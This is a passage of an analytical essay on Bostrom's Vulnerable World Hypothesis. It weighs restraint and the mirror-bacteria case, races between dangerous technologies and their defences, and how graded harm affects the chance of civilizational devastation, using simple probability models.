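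The same problem affects secrets. In the late 1970s an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The writer, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment keep producing such weapons. Even if Morland was wrong, it doesn't follow that he wanted anyone to use a hydrogen bomb.

### How foresight can raise the risk

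Type 0 dangers are hidden by definition, since one that people recognized and took seriously would no longer be of this type. Restraint can therefore do nothing about them, however good foresight becomes.

Even when people foresee such a danger, rivalry may lead them to take the risk. Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had given a 1% chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead with the test.

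Warnings can also spread the knowledge they are meant to contain. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish their work on fission, though others wanted their papers in journals or considered openness a sacred value in science. A more recent argument among scientists over whether to publish certain bird flu results may have drawn more attention to them than publication would have. Bostrom concludes from such cases that scientific self-censorship has been half-hearted and ineffectual, but he fairly adds that we might never hear about the attempts that succeeded.

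Foreseeing a dangerous technology can give people a reason to search for it, as it did with the atomic bomb. After failing to keep fission research secret, Szilard and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and the American government responded by launching the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test, and Bostrom writes that even without spies it would have needed only another year or two.

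The table above can't show this effect, because in it people always reach the dangers they don't recognize. Suppose instead that researchers unaware of a certain danger would have a 40% chance of stumbling on it within a century. Once twenty capable actors know that it is possible, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 87% if each refrains with a probability of 99% per decade, and 18% if each refrains with a probability of 99.9%. If people recognize half of all dangers of this kind, r therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.63 with the less reliable actors and falls to 0.29 with the more reliable ones. Recognizing these dangers makes people safer only if each actor refrains with a probability above about 99.7% per decade.

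Nielsen's point that people find terrible weapons by directed search implies that some of those who can see into the urn will be looking for a black ball. This is the best reply to critics who say that assuming blindness exaggerates the danger. A published map of dangerous technologies would help these searchers too. Whether foresight lowers r depends on who has it and on how many of them can resist using it to find a black ball.

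### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to leave one possible black ball, mirror bacteria, in the urn. Many of the molecules of life are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living cells overwhelmingly use only one form of each. All known organisms have right-handed DNA, for example. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed.

Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that human antibodies wouldn't work against such a bacterium. Antibiotics might not work either, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail to detect it. It might also evade the immune systems of crops, livestock and wild animals. If so, it could multiply through people and ecosystems with very little to stop it.

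In December 2024, 38 biologists set out the danger of mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They had at first doubted that the risk could be so serious, but they concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. They thought this would hinder useful research very little. The New York Times (2024) reported that they wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism, which they thought scientists could make within a few decades. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning.

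They decided to warn everybody rather than speak privately to their colleagues. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the warning, defends this choice by arguing that people can avoid the threat "only if we have common knowledge of it". That is plausible here, because the idea was already public and an attacker who learned of it now would still have decades of difficult science ahead. The same publicity would be reckless for a weapon that anyone could make from household materials.

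The response since then has been unusually broad. According to Think Global Health, funders and policymakers joined researchers in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life is growing.

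The most concrete step by a government came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Researchers who fail to recognize and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't stop privately funded work, and stopping it would require new legislation, according to another footnote. The policy also generally allows people to design new organisms on a computer, as long as they don't then make them with federal money.

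No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article also reported that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) says some are pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research.

Restraint is also harder to target than the phrase "leave it in the urn" suggests. If people can only roughly foresee which research is dangerous, they will leave some white balls in the urn as well. The American policy covers far more than mirror life. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories will hinder the country's response to outbreaks. 虎嗅网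 reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks this policy could prove either too lax or too strict.

Mirror bacteria are good evidence against strong determinism. Experts saw the danger well before anyone could create the bacteria, and the people best placed to create them asked that the work not be allowed. Without that warning, a well-meaning laboratory might have continued until it succeeded, and mirror life could have been a Type 0 disaster. Foresight seems to have made it a danger that people can at least try to avoid.

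The mirror life case is weaker evidence that restraint will last. Ireland reports that scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, so governments were still paying for work on it 27 years after that warning. Researchers have also given up something they couldn't yet do. Experts put mirror life another 10 to 30 years away, and a promise not to build it is much easier to keep now than it will be when a laboratory is one step from success. No state is known to want it as a weapon, and its benefits would be small. Restraint would be much harder to sustain for a technology that promised great wealth or military power.

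Research that would make mirror life easier to create is continuing, for good reasons. Mirror-image proteins may make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body, and other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Ireland describes the worry that combined progress in these two fields could put a mirror cell within reach of a terrorist, a rogue state or a curious scientist. Bostrom's image of strings between the balls fits this case well, since people can renounce mirror life and still bring it closer through related research.

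The number of capable actors could then grow. If 200 actors instead of 20 could make a mirror bacterium, and each had a 99.9% chance of refraining per decade, the chance that all of them would refrain for a century would fall from 82% to about 13.5%. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November 2026 that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could make it harder to break a ban in secret, but it would do little to deter someone who wanted the bacterium to spread.

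### Would people eventually reach it?

Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". As a forecast for the next century, this is too strong. It treats r as 1, but r was only 0.93 even with the fairly unreliable actors in the example, which is already slightly too low for the strict version of the hypothesis if "extremely likely" means at least 95%.

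But Bostrom says "eventually", and his hypothesis has no deadline. If twenty actors each refrain with a probability of 99.9% per decade, the chance that they all refrain for a thousand years is only about 13.5%. With any constant risk of a lapse, however small, that chance approaches zero over time. The sentence is therefore roughly right about dangers that nobody recognizes, provided that research continues in the relevant field. It is also roughly right about recognized dangers if people never get better at leaving them alone.

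The odds of restraint might improve over time. If each actor's chance of giving in started at 0.1% per decade and halved every century, there would be a 67% chance that all twenty actors held out forever. Such an improvement isn't guaranteed, and a growing number of capable actors would work against it, but the urn model doesn't rule it out. So "will" should be "may" for any danger that people can foresee.

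Restraint would count against Bostrom's hypothesis only if it grew stronger through norms and ordinary treaties, without a world authority to enforce it. Mirror bacteria are an early test of whether it can, and restraint will become harder once somebody is able to make them.

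## When a protective technology arrives in time

If people build a dangerous technology, the outcome depends on whether they already have a defence against it. The four-factor calculation represents this as w, the chance that misuse begins before anyone has deployed an adequate defence. The running example sets w at 0.5, but nobody has a well-supported figure. It could plausibly be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on which technologies come first and how quickly they spread. The critics' point that inventions make one another more or less dangerous therefore matters more for w than for any other factor.

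### Vulnerabilities that open and close

Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, with a window of vulnerability in between. In the easy nukes story, the window opens when somebody discovers an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion. It closes when people can affordably prevent such explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when society has declined so far that nobody can make the bombs. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even after such a decline, the world could stay vulnerable if enough finished bombs were left over.

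If no protective technology is possible and society doesn't decline, the world becomes what Bostrom calls permanently vulnerable. He suggests that protective technology against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

Ideally, a protective technology comes before the destructive one. Failing that, Bostrom wants the gap between them to be as short as possible, so that people can get through it with other countermeasures or luck. The start of the gap may also be the safest part. For the first several years, a new weapon might require special equipment and training that put it beyond the average person, and during that time screening the staff of a few laboratories would help.

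### An antidote for every black ball

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok uses the idea of closing windows to make a four-step argument for faster progress. He keeps the urn model's assumption of blindness but drops its assumption of independence.

1. Technological maturity, the stage at which people have nearly every capability that is feasible, is stable. A civilization that discovered all possible technologies at once would be safe.
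2. Every black ball must therefore have at least one antidote somewhere in the urn.
3. Drawing more balls at once makes it more likely that the antidote comes out before the black ball or together with it.
4. Drawing faster shortens the wait for any antidote that comes out afterwards.

He counts many things as antidotes. Against easy nukes, he suggests buildings that can withstand explosions, or vehicles powered by the same cheap explosions, which would let people live farther apart, so each bomb would do less damage. Greater wealth also counts, because a richer society can afford more protection.

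The second step is the weakest. Tabarrok supports it partly by arguing that if there are hundreds of millions of white balls for each black one, every black ball should have a white ball that counteracts it. But a large number of white balls doesn't show that any of them counteracts a particular black ball. He also infers that the antidotes exist from the stability of technological maturity, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that maturity is stable because they doubt that the antidotes exist.

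Elsewhere in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Bostrom mentions a possible reason to expect protective technologies. Because energy is conserved, perhaps any technology powerful and cheap enough to destroy civilization would also be powerful and cheap enough to build a much tougher one. He offers this only as an example of the kind of theory that could settle the question. The argument has some force for bombs, since cheap explosions would mean cheap energy, but little for pathogens, because a virus uses its victims' energy and supplies none to the defenders.

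Tabarrok illustrates the third step with an urn that holds only a black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out first half the time. If they draw both together, nobody is exposed to it. Drawing two at a time eliminates the risk only because the urn holds no other balls. If the same pair sits among 1,000 balls and people draw ten at a time, the black ball still has about a 49.5% chance of coming out in an earlier handful than its antidote. To halve the original 50% risk, they would have to draw 500 balls at a time.

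When there are many dangers, at least one is likely to arrive before its antidote, even if every danger has one. With ten such pairs in random order, every antidote comes out before its own danger only once in 1,024 times. The odds are better if each danger has several antidotes and any one of them would be enough. With three, a given danger comes out before all of its antidotes only a quarter of the time.

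The argument from speed is better, because it works even if the weapon comes before the antidote. Suppose a weapon is due in 10 years and its antidote in 30. If progress doubles in speed, the weapon arrives in 5 years and the antidote in 15, so the window between them shrinks from 20 years to 10. If people take five years on average to misuse a weapon that has no antidote, with the same chance each year, civilization has about a 2% chance of surviving a 20-year window and a 14% chance of surviving a 10-year one. At ten times the original speed, the window lasts 2 years and the chance of surviving it is 67%.

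### Discovery is not deployment

Tabarrok imagined a technology that would let small groups alter a planet's atmosphere, which would be dangerous until people lived on many planets. The commenter who objected that an antidote might not be everywhere in time replied that people could work out how to settle space before inventing this technology and still all die, if somebody ruined the atmosphere before any self-sustaining settlement existed.

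The same commenter asked readers whether they would feel confident about surviving if humanity discovered every possible technology tomorrow. Tabarrok answered that this is a matter of opinion until people understand technology much better. But the first step of his argument depends on the answer. There is a good reason not to feel confident, because someone could use a simple weapon the same day, while a vaccine would still need factories, trials and people willing to take it.

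A defence can arrive in time and still fail where it hasn't been adopted. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm exploited that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers that didn't have the fix.

A more general worry is that some weapons need to be used only once, while some defences have to work everywhere and all the time. The commenter countered that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Some defences can also succeed without protecting everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an epidemic stops growing once a little over two thirds of people are immune. Easy nukes are harder to defend against, because protecting two thirds of the world's cities would not protect the rest.

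Tabarrok answered the objection by arguing that relative cost decides the matter. He suggested that vaccines at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents might counter a virus that costs $5 per infection. Cost matters, but cost per person is a poor measure of it. A virus that spreads by itself costs the attacker almost nothing per infection, so any vaccine would cost more per person. Yet vaccinating eight billion people at $1 each would cost $8 billion, less than 0.01% of world GDP (over $100 trillion). The defenders could afford to spend thousands of times more than the attacker.

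Defenders would struggle if every new virus needed its own vaccine. Vaccinating against a thousand viruses would cost $8 trillion, or several per cent of world GDP, even if factories and clinics could keep up. Bostrom's test, whether protection is reasonably affordable, is therefore better than a comparison of prices. It also favours defences that work against many threats at once, such as masks or clean indoor air.

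### A race between three rates

We can turn the argument about speed into a simple model with three yearly rates:

- h is the rate at which the dangerous technology arrives.
- g is the rate at which people finish deploying a defence.
- m is the rate at which somebody misuses the technology once it exists and nobody has a defence.

A rate of 0.05 means that the event has roughly a 5% chance of happening in any given year and takes 20 years on average. When two such events are racing, the chance that a particular one comes first is its share of their combined rate. The danger therefore arrives before the defence with probability h/(h + g). If it does, misuse comes before the defence with probability m/(m + g). Multiplying the two gives

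w = h/(h + g) × m/(m + g).

Suppose that h and g are both 0.05 and m is 0.2. The danger comes before the defence half the time. In those cases, misuse also comes before the defence 80% of the time, so w is 40%. The table shows what happens when some of the rates are ten times higher. The last column keeps the other three factors at their values in the running example, which multiply to 0.2.

| What becomes ten times faster | h | g | m | w | Chance of devastation |
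|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 40% | 8% |
| Discovery of the danger and defence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 14% | 2.9% |
| Discovery, defence and misuse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 8% |
| Discovery only | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 73% | 14.5% |
| Discovery and misuse | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 89% | 17.7% |

The second row is Tabarrok's case, and it supports him. When dangers and defences speed up together, the first race is unchanged but the window becomes shorter, so w falls by almost two thirds. The third row shows that speed helps only because would-be killers don't become quicker too. Faster progress may not change their motives, but m also depends on how many people have the weapon and how easy it is to use. If the same progress gives ten times as many people the weapon, the benefit could disappear.

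The rates are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that people can deploy the defence before the danger exists, which is possible for masks but usually not for a vaccine against a particular virus. If work on the defence can begin only once the danger has arrived, the first fraction is 1. Then w is 80% at the original rates and about 29% if discovery and defence are both ten times faster. The early period Bostrom describes, when the technology is difficult to use, would lower w. If nobody could misuse the technology for its first five years, the original 40% would fall to 31%.

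### Does speed matter at all?

In the original urn model, drawing faster doesn't change the total risk, because the same balls are drawn sooner. A commenter made this point in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Tabarrok's conclusion therefore depends on a feature the simple urn lacks, a danger that lasts for as long as people have the technology and no defence.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes transition risk, which comes from developing a new technology, from state risk, which comes from living with technologies that already exist. An experiment that might go fatally wrong carries transition risk. Running it ten years earlier doesn't change that risk, although faster experimentation can raise transition risk if the danger grows more than in proportion to the speed. State risk builds up over time, so reaching safety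 sooner reduces it.

They conclude that if there is any state risk, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress once dangerous technologies exist, but it doesn't support going as fast as possible, because the best rate can still be finite. Type 0 accidents are mostly transition risk, so faster progress offers little protection against them.

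Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes a society willing to pay more for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall as people get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's as showing that faster growth means more danger each year but fewer dangerous years. This mechanism raises g, since wealth pays for defences. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who chooses how much safety to buy for everyone, and the semi-anarchic default condition has no such planner. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. Rich countries might therefore buy plenty of masks and vaccines and still race to build weapons.

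The claim in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier working paper (2024) is about "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every field speeds up equally. In the table, this is the difference between 14% and 73%.

### A century of progress in a decade

AI is unlikely to speed up everything equally. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, we will more likely than not see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate this would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, and they expect AI's contribution to grow by far more than that, even after allowing for slow experiments and limited equipment.

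MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every process sped up equally, the same history would happen faster, as in the third row of the table. But people's thinking and institutions don't speed up with technology, so the effect is like slowing them down. They imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening at their usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

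Research would speed up unevenly. They expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Progress in drug development would be slower, because human trials take time. This pattern is worrying for engineered pathogens, since designing one might be partly a computational problem, while proving that a vaccine works and giving it to billions of people mostly isn't. An attacker would still have to do laboratory work, so h might not rise tenfold either, but he wouldn't have to wait for regulatory approval.

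Design can account for very little of the delay in deploying a protective technology, as the Covid vaccines show. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators first authorized a Covid vaccine that December, and a year later about half of the world's people were still not fully vaccinated. A better AI designer could have saved only a few days. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice.

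Vaccines usually take much longer than Moderna's Covid vaccine did, and Moderna could work so fast only because scientists had spent decades developing the method. AI could bring the next such method forward by years. Covid also killed far less than 15% of humanity, and governments facing something worse might accept shorter trials and distribute vaccines faster. Because Covid is only one case, it is more useful for identifying where delays occur than for predicting how long they will last.

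In the model, if discovery speeds up tenfold and m stays the same, g has to rise about 3.4 times to keep w at 40%, so defences can speed up by less than discovery does. But suppose half of the original 20-year wait for a defence is research and half is deployment. Making the research ten times faster cuts the wait only to 11 years, which raises g about 1.8 times and leaves w at roughly 58%. Getting w back to 40% would also require people to deploy the defence about twice as fast.

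That seems achievable, since governments could arrange permits, stockpiles and spare factory capacity in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stores of advanced protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens, which people can put in place before anyone knows what the threat will be. They also expect robots to eventually build factories much faster, but they think robots would spread gradually at first, so many dangerous discoveries could come before construction speeds up.

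MacAskill and Moorhouse think explosive progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but they don't argue that fast progress is worse overall. The model shows how these two positions can be consistent. If neither the danger nor the defence exists at the start, the chance of misuse in the first year is about 0.4% with the original rates. It rises to about 2.9% if discovery and defence both speed up tenfold, and to 3.9% if only discovery does. Those two first-year risks are similar, but the chance of misuse over the whole race is 14% when both speed up and 73% when only discovery does. A rise in yearly risk is therefore weak evidence about whether faster progress makes civilization less safe in the long run.

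### Buying time

Slowing only the dangerous technology has a different effect from slowing everything. If people postpone it by ten years while work on the defence continues at the original rate, they have a 39% chance of fully deploying the defence before the danger can arrive, and w falls from 40% to 24%.

Even short delays can matter, as Bostrom says in a footnote about a one-month shift. With the same rates, a shift of that length lowers w by about 0.17 percentage points and the chance of devastation by about 0.03 percentage points. At Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, this is comparable to saving about 400,000 lives on average. The rates are made up, but the result would still be large if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

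*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers another reason to go slowly. In its model, waiting gives people time to learn about a technology's risks and develop safeguards, and a harmful technology may become harder to make safe once it is widely used. If so, spreading a dangerous technology quickly would lower g as well as raise m.

Delay becomes harder to achieve when research is accelerating. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, derives a formula for how much later developers reach a milestone if they put a smaller share of their resources into research. If progress is proportional to the resources used, and those resources grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year, halving the share going to research delays a milestone five years away by only about 1.3 years. With the original rate of defence, this delay lowers w from 40% to 37%. If discovery and defence were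 both ten times faster, it would lower w from 14% to 7%, because people would get much more defensive work done in the same 1.3 years.

Tabarrok objects that governments are bad at slowing only the dangerous technologies. Regulators who try to block one black ball will block other technologies too, and some of those may protect against it. His example is enriching uranium with lasers, which could help make both nuclear power and bombs. If the United Nations banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would probably obey while North Korea and Iran might not, so the ban could stop most of the peaceful work but little of the dangerous work.

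Tabarrok's warning is fair, but a policy doesn't have to be targeted very precisely to lower w. Halving both h and g raises w from 40% to 44%, as he would expect, but halving h alone lowers it to 27%. If a policy halves h, w falls as long as the policy slows defences by less than about 41%. The ban in his laser example would fail this test if it barely affected the dangerous users. A rule against making mirror bacteria would probably pass easily, since few defences depend on making them.

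### If attack stays cheaper

All of this assumes that a defence eventually arrives. Bostrom warns that differential development alone can't solve vulnerabilities in which destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity. In the model, g is then zero and w is 1. Because the window never closes, faster progress can't shorten it and only brings the disaster closer. Tabarrok said he couldn't prove that such technologies don't exist, but he doubted that they do.

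Weapons that favour the attacker today are only weak evidence that attackers will still have the advantage at technological maturity. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a swarm of small drones is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against, but people may not have had time to develop cheap defences. Showing that a vulnerability is permanent requires showing that no affordable defence is possible, which is at least as hard as showing that every danger has an affordable defence.

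If one danger in five has no affordable defence and the rest follow the second row of the table, w is about 31% instead of 14%. It can't fall below 20% however fast progress becomes. People would have to deal with the remaining dangers by not building the technologies or by leaving the semi-anarchic default condition.

The strict version of the hypothesis requires w to be at least 95%, and no row of the table reaches that. With the original rates for discovery and misuse, w would reach 95% for a single danger only if the defence took nearly 500 years to arrive on average. Anyone who defends the strict version by relying on one technology therefore has to argue that attack keeps its advantage more or less forever.

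A defender of the hypothesis could instead give up the claim that one technology is enough and rely on several. If each had a 40% chance that misuse came before the defence, and the outcomes were independent, six technologies would give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Even at Tabarrok's 14%, ten would give a 79% chance. But this calculation again assumes independence, and a society that is good at deploying one defence will probably be good at deploying the next.

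## Without all-or-nothing harm: how graded damage adds up

People could misuse a dangerous technology before there is a defence and still not devastate civilization. The four-factor calculation therefore includes d, the chance that the harm reaches the devastation threshold, which is 0.5 in the running example. The simple urn model doesn't need this factor because every ball in it either destroys civilization or doesn't.

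A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* objected that "there are no white or black balls, there is only gray," and thought that people can already make weapons of mass destruction fairly easily and that regulators and police have adjusted. This is a reasonable complaint about the urn, but Bostrom's formal definition doesn't require any technology to be purely black. It sets a threshold on a scale of harm that runs from none to extinction. A disaster reaches the threshold if it kills 15% of the world's people or more than halves world output for over a decade. One that killed 16% of humanity would count and one that killed 14% would not, though the two would be about equally terrible. The hypothesis therefore depends on how far up the scale a misused technology is likely to go.

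### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness is clearest in two weapons that a team of five can make in a year: a small nuclear bomb ("moderately easy nukes") and a pathogen that can kill billions from one release ("moderately easy bio-doom").

If one in a million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would use such a weapon, there are 8,200 willing users. Even if they all found one another, they would form only 1,640 teams of five. If every team succeeded and each bomb killed 100,000 people, 164 million people would die, or 2% of humanity. The teams would have to do this every year for more than seven years to reach the threshold. With the pathogen, one successful team is enough. If each team had a 0.1% chance of success in a given year, there would be an 81% chance that at least one succeeded. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably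 be destroyed within a few years.

Bombs might meet the economic part of the definition before the part about deaths. Ruining a few hundred of the richest cities could plausibly halve world output while killing far fewer than 1.2 billion people, although output would have to stay that low for over a decade to count.

### How many attacks would be enough?

A weapon that one person can make alone is more dangerous than one that takes a team, because its users don't have to find each other. Suppose any of the 8,200 willing people could act alone, and each successful use killed a million people. Reaching the 15% threshold, about 1.23 billion deaths, would then require 1,230 of the 8,200 to succeed, which is also 15%. The percentages match because there is one willing person per million people, so if each killed a million, together they could kill everyone.

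The number of uses that must succeed depends on how deadly each one is. The table gives the figures for Bostrom's five roughly equally likely levels, which range from a million deaths to the death of everyone alive.

| Deaths per successful use | Successful uses needed | Share of the 8,200 who must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,230 | 15% |
| 10 million | 123 | 1.5% |
| 100 million | 13 | 0.16% |
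| 1 billion | 2 | 0.02% |
| Everyone | 1 | 0.01% |

Most of the 8,200 would presumably fail to get the technology, lose their nerve or make a mistake. If 0.1% succeed, there are about eight successful uses, which is enough for devastation at the last two levels. If 1% succeed, there are about 82, which is enough at the last three. With five equally likely levels, d is 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, compared with 0.5 in the running example. The total chance of devastation would then be 8% or 12% instead of 10%.

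A tenfold difference in the success rate changes d by only 0.2, so on these assumptions we don't need to know the rate very precisely. But both values of d are far below the 95% that the strict version of the hypothesis requires. Reaching 95% would take a technology that crossed the line at all five levels, with at least 15% of the willing users succeeding.

The threshold also excludes some enormous disasters. With a success rate of 0.1%, a technology at the hundred-million level would kill about 820 million people, around ten times as many as the Second World War, and add nothing to d. A critic could fairly call this absurd, but disasters below the threshold account for only about 5% of the expected deaths in this example, because the two highest levels each kill nearly everyone. If Bostrom's five levels are equally likely, treating harm as all-or-nothing makes little difference to the expected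 number of deaths.

Counting deaths this way assumes the attacks come close together. Bostrom defines devastation as a destructive "event", and eight attacks spread over a century might not count as a single event. The world's population currently grows by about 70 million a year, so it would keep growing even if an attack killed a hundred million people every twelve years.

### Halving the apocalyptic residual

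Bostrom's claim that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10% comes from distributing probability in the same way. He treats the number of willing people needed to cause devastation as roughly log-uniform, so it is about as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

Suppose the number of willing people needed for devastation is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale of k tenfold steps. Halving the number of willing people moves it down this scale by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3 of a step. This prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old number and the new one, which has a probability of 0.3/k. That is 10% for three steps and 5% for six. The range from a million deaths per use to 8.2 billion spans 3.9 steps, which gives 7.7%.

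These figures are percentage-point reductions in d. They equal the percentage reduction in risk only if d started close to 1, which it does if we count a technology as Type 1 only when it makes devastation extremely likely. If d starts at 0.5, a reduction of 7.7 points removes about 15% of the risk.

Having fewer willing people would also delay the first attack, which leaves more time for a defence to arrive. In the earlier race model, the danger arrives before the defence half the time. In those cases, halving the rate of misuse from 0.2 to 0.1 a year lowers the chance that misuse also comes before the defence from 80% to 67%, so w falls from 40% to 33%. With e at 0.5, r at 0.8, d at 0.5 and w at 40%, the chance of devastation is 8%. Halving the number of willing people lowers w to 33% and d to about 0.42, which cuts that chance to about 5.6%, or by almost 30%. Ćirković's proposal to shrink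 the apocalyptic residual by deradicalizing people therefore looks more useful than Bostrom's figure suggests. Halving the number of such people worldwide would still be very hard, and nobody could be sure of having done it.

### A model without an urn

It is possible to estimate how long a vulnerable civilization would last without mentioning an urn at all. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, did so with two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance that civilization is still going after y years is

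C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

Each of the E holders refrains in a given year with probability 1 − P, so all of them refrain for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). The median lifetime is therefore about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean is always less than 1/(EP) years.

Sotos counts two people who could end civilization today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of at least a thousand years, each must have no more than a 0.035% chance a year of ending it. Biotechnology could enormously increase the number of such people. To see by how much, Sotos searched a medical research database for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 and found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. If a future discovery gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and each had a one in ten million chance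 a year of using it, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within 10 years and a 50% chance within about 700. If the number of such people grew by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

This helps the defenders, because the model needs only one technology and many people who have it. It doesn't matter whether inventions are independent of one another or whether anyone foresaw this one. But Sotos assumes most of what the critics dispute: that the technology exists, that people have reached it, that they don't find a lasting defence, and that its first use always ends civilization. In effect, e, r and d are all 1. Sotos acknowledges the assumption about first use, and says that the model ignores how a near miss would affect the population or people's psychology.

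If harm comes in degrees but people learn nothing from it, the formula needs only a small change. For example, if one use in ten is bad enough to end civilization, the median lifetime is ten times longer, about 7,000 years instead of 700. That is a big difference to the people living through it, but civilization still ends eventually.

The model also treats P as fixed. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would only shorten civilization's lifetime. That is right if some holders are more dangerous than others, but wrong if we are unsure how dangerous people are in general. If E × P is exactly 0.001, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, the average is the same but the chance of survival is 57%. For the same reason, correlation between dangers made the urn less likely to contain any black ball.

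Sotos also summarizes a 2013 model by Cooper in which harm is a matter of degree. The population starts at ten billion and grows by 2% a year. Each person has a one in ten million chance a year of releasing a biological agent that kills about half the population. On average, it takes 8,000 years for the population to fall below 4,000, which counts as extinction in the model.

Almost all of the 8,000 years would come after a disaster far beyond Bostrom's threshold, so the long time to extinction tells us little about how soon devastation would come. Ten billion people would make attacks at a rate of about a thousand a year, killing nearly everyone within weeks. Attacks would become rarer as the population shrank, until growth offset the deaths at a few hundred thousand people.

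### If larger disasters are rarer

The values of 0.4 and 0.6 for d depend heavily on Bostrom's suggestion that the five levels are equally likely. He offers it as a rough way to express wide uncertainty, and gives no evidence that a technology able to kill everyone is as likely as one able to kill a million people per use. The table shows how d changes if each level is less likely than the one below it.

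| Probability of each level compared with the one below | d if 0.1% succeed | d if 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| A tenth | 0.001 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the running example's chance of devastation falls from 10% to at most 0.2%. Disasters below the threshold account for almost three quarters of the expected deaths, so an all-or-nothing scale would miss most of the harm. The tail in this row is still heavy by statisticians' standards, and a thin one would bring d even closer to zero. No other consequence of dropping binary harm affects the total as much.

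Nobody has data that could settle which row is right, since no small group has ever killed a million people. Bostrom calls even the attacks of 11 September 2001 insignificantly small by the standards of his paper. But the choice of row should depend on the kind of technology. A bomb can't kill more people than live within its reach, and the largest cities have about 40 million inhabitants, so easily made bombs would stay within roughly the first two levels unless they caused something like a famine. At those levels, a success rate of 1% is too low to reach the threshold. A pathogen could reach the higher levels because it spreads by itself. It would therefore make sense to use something like the last row for bombs and a row nearer the first for pathogens, which is another reason to regard biology as the most worrying source of a Type 1 technology.

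### Warnings that arrive and warnings that don't

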